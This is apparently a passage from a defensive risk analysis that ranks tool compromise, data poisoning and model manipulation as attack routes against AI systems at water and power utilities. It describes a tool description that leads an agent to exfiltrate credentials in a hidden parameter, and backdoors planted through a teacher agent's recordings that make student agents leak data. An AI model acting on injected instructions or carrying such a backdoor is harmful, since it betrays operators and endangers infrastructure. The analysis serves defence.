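All these rankings treat the routes as separate, but an attacker can use one to open another.

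**From a tool to the model file.** The attack starts when an engineer connects a malicious tool to an agent on a workstation. Huang and colleagues demonstrated the next step, in which the tool's description makes the agent copy credentials into an extra parameter called "sidenote". In some programs, the approval window showed the parameter's full value only if the user scrolled sideways, so a hurried user would approve the call without seeing it. The rest is an ordinary intrusion, in which the attacker can replace the pump model with his own version if one of the stolen credentials has write access to the model registry.

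The value of *a* for model manipulation therefore depends on the value of *a* for tool compromise. Suppose a utility has a 5% chance a year of installing a malicious tool, and one such tool in five yields a credential that can write to the registry. The attacker then has a 1% chance a year of reaching the model this way. If the chance of a direct break-in to the registry is 0.5%, the tool is the more likely way in. Limiting the credential to reading the registry would block this route, as would a signature check on the server if the signing key is stored elsewhere.

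Developers increasingly let a strong "teacher" agent perform tasks, record what it does, and fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) attacked this process by hiding, in web pages and tool outputs, a trigger and an instruction to send private information to an outside server. When the teacher obeyed, its recording became a training example that linked the trigger to the leak, without the attacker ever touching the training set.

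The attack poisoned 200 of 4,000 examples (5%) in the shop-assistant test and 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) in the web-browsing test. Boisvert and colleagues report that this attack worked, as did poisoning the recordings directly and starting from a backdoored model. A small number of poisoned examples was enough to make agents leak user information more than 80% of the time. Four filters and one method that inspects a model's parameters failed to detect or prevent this.

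The student models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved industrial equipment. Still, a utility that fine-tunes a small model on its main agent's past work orders would be using the same process. It would also lose easy recovery, the defender's main advantage in a tool compromise, because disconnecting the corrupted source stops the teacher from reading it but doesn't remove the backdoor from the student. Another part of Article 15 of the AI Act addresses a similar problem, requiring providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

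The backdoored agents in *Malice in Agentland* leaked information through connections that companies install on purpose, such as logging services and links to customer databases. Inspecting these tools would reveal nothing wrong, because the fault is in the model, which controls when they are called and what they send. Boisvert and colleagues note that if outgoing connections are blocked, the same kind of backdoor could change permissions or delete data instead.

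Checking the agent's final answer may not help either. Shahriar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a backdoored agent called untrusted services during its work but still gave the correct answer. As few as 30 poisoned examples were enough, and the attack worked up to 100% of the time. At a water company, such an agent could use its genuine work-order tool to cancel an inspection while drawing up a good pumping schedule. Least privilege, which gives the agent only the permissions it needs, would contain this whatever caused the bad decision.

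### Counting by entry or by effect

These chains make the ranking depend on where an analyst records the incident. Imagine ten incidents at a group of utilities:

| What happened | Incidents | Route by entry | Route by final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious tool misused its own access | 2 | Tool compromise | Tool compromise |
| A malicious tool stole a credential, and the attacker replaced a model | 5 | Tool compromise | Model manipulation |
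| A false tool output became training data | 2 | Tool compromise | Data poisoning |
| A model that arrived with a backdoor misused a sound tool | 1 | Model manipulation | Harmful tool call, counted as tool compromise |

Tool compromise accounts for nine of the ten incidents when they are classified by entry point, and model manipulation accounts for one. When the same incidents are classified by final effect, model manipulation accounts for five, tool compromise for three and data poisoning for two. The second classification can be loose, since it counts the incident in the last row as tool compromise even though no tool was compromised.

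Research on agents shows a similar split. When Shahriar and colleagues sorted papers by the channel an attack used, the most common was the conversation, meaning the user's request and the standing instructions, at 56.8%. Tool responses appeared in 24 of the 74 papers they could classify. When they sorted by the stage at which the agent failed, reasoning came first, with 54 of 78 papers, and the choice of action second, with 41. Some papers appear under several headings. An attack on an agent's memory, for example, can enter through an ordinary question and change an action many turns later. These figures partly reflect the fact that conversations are the easiest to test, so they don't show what attackers prefer.

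Counting incidents by entry point is better for deciding where to spend money on prevention, since blocking the malicious tool would have stopped nine of the ten imagined incidents. Counting them by final effect is more useful for planning recovery. The utilities would need a clean model file in five cases and a way to find bad training records in two. A plan that only covered disconnecting tools would leave them unprepared for those cases.

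A utility that adds up the severity of all three routes has to count each attack chain under only one of them. In the registry example, the 1% chance of reaching the model through a tool is part of both the 5% chance of a malicious tool and the chance of an altered model, which is about 1.5% once direct break-ins are included. Adding 5% and 1.5% would count those attacks twice and give 6.5%, but the chance that at least one of the two routes is used is about 5.5%.

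## Ranking the three routes in five deployments

A utility has to rank the routes separately for each AI system it runs, because attackers may be able to reach the training data in one system and the tools in another. The five systems below range from a forecaster that only produces numbers to an agent that can change a setpoint. Most of the probabilities in the severity formula are guesses, so each ranking has a confidence level. High confidence means the top route would probably stay first even if the guessed chances of access were wrong by a factor of ten. Medium means it would probably stay first if they were wrong by a factor of about two, and low means a smaller error could change the order.

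### A load forecaster retrained on meter data

Load forecasting has the best evidence of real use. Hydro-Québec began using neural networks for it in October 2023 and now treats them as its main model, as Thomas reports in *Redefining load forecasting and management*. ISO New England's *Create Demand Forecast* (2023), a procedure valid until December 2025, had staff combine several neural networks with other methods to forecast demand up to six days ahead. Stanway and Wexler describe a working system for the Texas grid in *Using Smart Meter Data to Forecast Grid Scale Electricity Demand*.

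An attacker could change the training data through the meters, the archive that combines their readings, or a data supplier. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) reviews research in which attackers take over smart meters and alter their readings. It also covers a poisoning method that gets past an outlier filter, but notes that the method depends on the model's parameters and transfers poorly to other models. The regional forecast discussed earlier was much harder to shift than the household energy model in *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021), where poisoning 10% of the data changed predictions by up to 287%.

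The live weather feed is easier to reach, because it comes from outside the company. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) altered only the temperatures in that feed, by at most 4 degrees Fahrenheit. This raised the average error of three neural networks from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. The attacker didn't know the models' parameters, but had either a copy of the training data or permission to query the models repeatedly. In a simulation with Swiss demand and seven generators, the false forecasts left too little generation running on 27% to 31% of days, so the operator had to disconnect customers. A real operator would do better, because the simulated one couldn't start more generators during the day or buy power from a neighbour.

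A forecast affects which power stations the operator starts and how much power it buys, but people check it first. ISO New England had its forecasters compare several weather suppliers and, if the suppliers disagreed, consult other sources such as the National Weather Service. A daily report listed how accurate each supplier and each model had been over the past seven days, so that staff could give a poor model less weight. Staff updated the forecast when actual demand differed from it by more than 400 megawatts and the gap seemed likely to last. A temperature four degrees off might pass as ordinary disagreement between forecasters for a day or two, but probably not for weeks.

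The accuracy report could miss a backdoor, because the model forecasts well until the trigger appears. When Chen and colleagues triggered their GridTroj backdoor in a simulated power-buying task, costs rose to 18.5% above the best possible, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. Two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at finding the poisoned data. But the attacker has to alter both the training data and the live inputs. In the same comparison, altering only the live inputs of a different type of forecaster raised costs to 10.3% above the best possible. An attacker who can already do that may not think poisoning the training data is worth the extra work.

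Tool compromise therefore ranks first here, followed by data poisoning and model manipulation. Confidence is low because the order depends on how quickly staff notice each kind of error.

### An anomaly detector retrained on plant data

CISA and its partner agencies list anomaly detection among the uses of AI but don't say how many plants use it. Sheh and Stanley say infrastructure "may" use AI to monitor plants, and they pair this use with hardening against hostile input and a check for conditions in which no one has verified the model.

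Anyone who can change a sensor, the historian or the labels on old data can write to the detector's training set. Changing the model itself requires access to the server or registry that holds it. The detector's only output is an alarm, so poisoning it does no harm until a fault or another attack occurs, and fixed alarm limits and trips still work even then. This may change, because CISA and its partners expect that software safety thresholds can move from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as plants gain experience. In a plant that makes this change, poisoned training data could affect the safety thresholds too.

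Data poisoning is the most severe route here. Each retraining gives the attacker another chance, small amounts of false data made several detectors miss attacks in the water-plant experiments, and a missing alarm attracts no attention. Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) review similar attacks on detectors of electricity theft and smart-meter tampering in *Data Poisoning*. They argue that power-grid researchers assume training is secure and so have studied poisoning less than attacks on live inputs. That assumption is hard to defend when a detector learns from the same sensors it monitors.

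Model manipulation comes second. It can create the same blind spot more precisely, but the attacker needs access to the model store, and the utility can undo the change by restoring one file. Falsifying the live readings comes third, because the attacker has to keep doing it throughout the attack and the detector is designed to catch it. Confidence in this ranking is medium.

### A fixed vendor model in controllers at many sites

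The guidance from CISA and its partners mentions vendor devices with built-in models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave, but not how many sites share one model.

The utility never retrains such a model, so false readings in its own historian can't poison it. Only the vendor's staff, or someone who has broken into the vendor's network, could change the model by altering its training data, build or updates. At the site, an attacker can falsify sensor readings or interfere with the internet connection that some devices need. The model's output may reach the equipment within seconds without passing through an operator, so protection depends on the controller's fixed limits and a separate trip system.

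Model manipulation comes first because one altered build reaches every site. Poisoning the vendor's training data comes second. It has the same reach, but the attacker has less control over the result and the vendor may filter out the poisoned examples. Falsified sensors come third because the attacker has to repeat the work at each site. Confidence in this ranking is medium, and only if the network couldn't cope with losing all the sites at once.

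### A language-model adviser that cannot act

There is little published evidence that utilities use advisers daily. The water-management framework for Jordan, for example, was only a proof of concept. Sheh and Stanley list diagnostic assistants that give a traceable reason for each recommendation.

Many people can add to the material such an adviser reads. Contractors submit fault reports, manufacturers send manuals and staff write log entries. Few of them could alter the model, which the utility usually rents or downloads. The adviser only produces text, so it can affect equipment only if someone acts on what it writes. That person can check a gauge or ask a colleague first, but may not if a pressure limit seems to come from the manufacturer's manual.

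Tool compromise, mostly through false documents, ranks first with medium confidence. Data poisoning ranks second if the utility fine-tunes the model on its own work orders. If the utility uses an unmodified model from a large developer, data poisoning and model manipulation are both unlikely, and there is little basis for ranking one above the other. All three routes are less severe than they would be for an agent with the same model and documents, because a person has to carry out the bad advice.

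### An agent that can change work orders or setpoints

ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies use scenarios as examples and name no utility that runs such an agent. The closest real case in Thomas's article is a trial by National Grid and the company Emerald AI in December 2025. For five days, AI software adjusted non-critical work in a data centre in response to grid conditions. The software controlled a customer's computers, not the grid's own equipment.

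An agent reads the same documents as an adviser and also relies on tool servers, whose publishers may be able to change the code at any time. Whoever controls one of these tools may gain the agent's permissions. An agent with access to setpoints can do harm within minutes, although range checks and an independent trip limit the damage. An agent that can only change work orders does harm more slowly but meets fewer automatic safeguards, since cancelling an inspection doesn't activate a trip.

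The agencies recommend separating agents that read from agents that act, having several agents approve actions of moderate consequence, and having a person also approve serious ones. Approval by other agents offers less protection if they run on the same model or read the same false report.

Tool compromise comes first with high confidence when the agent serves a single site. Model manipulation is second, because a backdoored model could misuse the same permissions. Data poisoning is third unless the utility fine-tunes the agent on records of its own work.

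| Deployment | Most severe | Second | Third | Confidence in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Tool compromise (false weather feed) | Data poisoning | Model manipulation | Low |
| Anomaly detector | Data poisoning | Model manipulation | Tool compromise | Medium |
| Vendor model at many sites | Model manipulation | Data poisoning at the vendor | Tool compromise | Medium, if the network can't lose all sites at once |
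| Adviser that can't act | Tool compromise (false documents) | Data poisoning, if fine-tuned locally | Model manipulation | Medium |
| Agent with write access | Tool compromise | Model manipulation | Data poisoning | High for one site |

### The load forecaster in numbers

Every input in the next table is illustrative. Poisoned records or an altered model make the forecast 6% too low, which costs €480,000 a day, as calculated earlier. A false weather feed makes the forecast 12% too low, an error within the range Chen, Tan and Zhang measured, and doubles the cost.

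| Illustrative input | Data poisoning | Model manipulation | Tool compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of access in a year | 2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance of causing the intended error | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of getting past the staff's checks | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per day | €480,000 | €480,000 | €960,000 |
| Days until staff correct it | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **Severity per year** | **about €27,000** | **about €12,000** | **about €65,000** |

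The earlier estimate of €115,000 a year for poisoned load records assumed that nobody noticed for 30 days. A weekly accuracy report that shortens this to seven days cuts the estimate by about three quarters. With the other inputs unchanged, poisoning is the most severe route only if it lasts more than about 17 days. The ranking is just as sensitive to the chance that an attacker reaches the weather feed. If that chance is 2% instead of 5% and poisoning lasts seven days, tool compromise and data poisoning are almost equal, at about €26,000 and €27,000 a year.

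These figures leave out the risk that the grid runs short of reserves and disconnects customers. Including it would probably add most to the severity of the false weather feed, because the feed causes a larger error and the attacker can choose the day.

### One site against many

A second example compares two systems at the same power company. Suppose the company runs one agent at one site and has a vendor's model in controllers at 200 substations. These inputs are illustrative too. If the agent has a 5% chance a year of tool compromise, the expected number of affected sites is

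0.05 × 1 = 0.05 a year

If someone has a 0.1% chance a year of altering the vendor's model, the expected number is

0.001 × 200 = 0.2 a year

By this measure, an attack on the vendor's model is four times as severe as one on the agent, even though it is 50 times less likely. The two are equal when the vendor's model controls 50 sites, since 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. With fewer sites, the agent is the greater risk, provided that the harm at each affected site is the same.

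The comparison changes if each substation has its own agent, with the same 5% risk separately at each site. The expected number of sites with a compromised tool is 0.05 × 200 = 10 a year, far more than 0.2. But those ten incidents would normally happen on different days, whereas an altered vendor model could affect all 200 sites in the same minute.

An average count of sites doesn't capture that difference. Suppose losing one substation costs €20,000 and losing all 200 at once causes a regional blackout costing €500 million. The ten separate incidents then cost €200,000 a year, and the expected loss from the vendor's model is 0.001 × €500 million, or €500,000 a year. Multiplying the average of 0.2 sites by €20,000 gives only €4,000 for the vendor's model, which is too low by a factor of 125 because it treats 200 simultaneous failures as separate ones.

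Simultaneous failures also use up the company's means of recovery. A company with enough trained staff to run ten substations by hand can cope with a compromised tool at one substation. But those staff could cover only a small fraction of the sites if 200 needed them at once, and the vendor's other customers would all be asking for its engineers too.

The company can't rely on experience to correct the average either. An event with a 0.1% chance of happening each year has about a 95% chance of not happening in 50 years, so a clean record over that time would barely help the company distinguish a 0.1% risk from no risk.

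### Which conditions reverse the order

Giving the anomaly detector write access may move tool compromise above data poisoning. If the plant lets the detector shut down pumps automatically, an attacker can stop them at once by falsifying a live reading. Taking write access away from an agent makes all three routes less severe, but doesn't change their order in the same way, because a backdoored model and a hijacked tool both lose the permission.

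Retraining frequency has little effect on the average time a model spends poisoned if each retraining carries the same risk. Suppose each retraining has a 2% chance of taking in enough false data to matter, and the damage lasts until the next one. A model retrained weekly runs that risk 52 times a year, with a week of damage each time it is poisoned, while a model retrained yearly runs it once, with a year of damage. Both average about seven days of damage a year.

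Frequent retraining does help a gradual attack, like the one on the alarm limit, which needs many rounds. Attackers also benefit when a model gives more weight to recent data, because they then have to falsify fewer readings. Some of ISO New England's neural networks gave more weight to the past two days, while NYISO, New York's grid operator, re-estimates its day-ahead models once a year, before June. If a detector never retrains, an attacker can poison it only before installation, so model manipulation ranks first.

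**A shared supplier** can reverse the ranking for a forecaster as well as an agent. According to the forecasting and metering company Itron, one of its directors wrote load-forecasting models used by seven grid operators in the United States, Canada and Australia. The seven may not all run the same file, but if they did and one alteration affected them all, the €12,000 for model manipulation in the example would become about €85,000 across the seven. That is more than the €65,000 for a false weather feed at one operator. But grid operators may also share a weather supplier, in which case a false feed from that supplier would multiply the €65,000 instead.

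**Human approval** matters more for the vendor's model than for the agent. If an operator had to approve each site's action and caught nine in ten bad ones, the expected number of affected sites would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the agent would become the bigger risk. The break-even point would rise from 50 sites to 500. But a controller that acts within seconds can't wait for approval. For the agent, approval blocks many bad decisions, whether a false document or a backdoored model caused them, but it doesn't block a tool that changes the number after approval, so tool compromise still ranks first.

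**An independent trip** rarely changes the order of the routes, because it responds to pressure or temperature whatever the cause. But it can change which agent is more dangerous. At a plant with a reliable trip, an agent that controls a setpoint may do less physical harm than one that controls work orders, because the latter could postpone the trip's tests. A trip also does not prevent the simultaneous shutdowns described earlier.

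**The attacker** has the largest effect on the ranking. An opportunist publishes a malicious tool or sends false documents and waits to see who is affected. He is unlikely to spend a year inside a vendor's build system. If his chance of altering the vendor's model is 0.01% a year, the break-even point is 500 sites, and tool compromise is the greater threat to nearly every company. A patient state might have a 1% chance, which lowers the break-even point to five sites. It may also prefer a backdoor that stays dormant until a crisis, since staff will probably notice a false weather feed within days. These percentages are illustrative, but a company that supplies a military base or a capital city has good reason to use the higher one.

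### Is tool compromise worst for agents with write access?

At a single site, tool compromise usually ranks first. The illustrative chances are 5% for tool compromise and 0.1% for an altered model, a 50-fold difference, so these guesses could be badly wrong without changing the ranking. Better models would only partly reduce the risk from tool compromise, because an attacker who alters tool code or steals credentials doesn't need to persuade the model.

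The claim that tool compromise is the most severe route fails when many sites use the same model and the attacker can alter it at the source. In the example, model manipulation is more severe above 50 sites, even on the plain average. The threshold is lower if the sites would fail together and the network can't absorb the loss. But if all those sites also use the same third-party tool, one malicious update can reach them all, and tool compromise is again the most severe.

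It can also fail for an agent with a small, closed set of tools. Suppose the utility wrote the tools itself, froze their code and supporting packages, and lets the agent read only numbers and fault codes from its own equipment. An attacker then has few ways to compromise the tools. But an altered model becomes the greater risk at one site only if these measures cut the chance of tool compromise from 5% to below 0.1%, and few utilities are likely to achieve that. A utility that does should then focus on where the model came from.

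An agent whose records become training data is a less obvious exception. If attacks are classified by the cost of repair, one that spreads through those records belongs under data poisoning.

The claim also leaves out systems without write access. Tool compromise ranks first for the adviser and, less certainly, for the load forecaster, because both depend on outside information. Write access increases the harm from a false input, but it doesn't make the input easier to falsify.

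### What each deployment should buy first

**For a load forecaster,** the first purchase should be weather data from a second supplier, fed to an older or simpler model that runs alongside the main one as an independent comparison. Hydro-Québec already runs its older models in parallel so that staff can investigate large differences. When the forecasts differ, the AI may be right. During a heatwave on 22 May 2024, the AI forecast was right, while the oldest model predicted the usual fall in demand and an operator had to correct it by 1,500 megawatts. According to Sylvain Clermont, who led a UN case study on the project, Hydro-Québec will stop using the old model once it is confident in the new one. That would save some work, but an attacker would have one less check to defeat.

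**For an anomaly detector,** the utility should first pay for the replay test described earlier and store the recorded attacks and faults where the historian's users can't change them. This costs little and tests for the failure that matters most. The plant should also keep its fixed limits, even if the detector seems to make them unnecessary.

**For a vendor model at many sites,** the best first purchase is a second supplier for some of them, which keeps each vendor's share within the limit discussed earlier. Adding one is expensive once the controllers are in place, so until the next replacement cycle the company should negotiate the right to turn off the AI features itself and return to conventional control. CISA and its partners recommend putting this right in the contract. They also suggest asking for a list of software components, details of where the vendor hosts its models, and notice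 of any sign that the AI could act inappropriately. The component list would not reveal an altered build, but the company could use it to identify which sites to check after the vendor reports one.

**For an adviser,** the utility should spend its money on securing the document store. Only named staff should be able to add or replace a manual, and each answer should link to its source passage so that an operator can see whether a pressure limit came from the manufacturer or from a contractor's report. The utility should also log the adviser's inputs and outputs, as CISA and its partners recommend in their example of a maintenance model with read-only access. If someone later finds a false manual, staff can use the log to find the advice that relied on it.

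**For an agent with write access,** the first step is to remove every permission it doesn't need, which may cost nothing. The first purchase should then be a small separate program that carries out the remaining actions. It should accept only a few types of command, enforce fixed ranges that the agent can't edit, and read the result back from the equipment through a separate connection. The agent should have no access to alarm limits or to work orders for safety equipment, even if a person then has to schedule the trip's annual test by hand.
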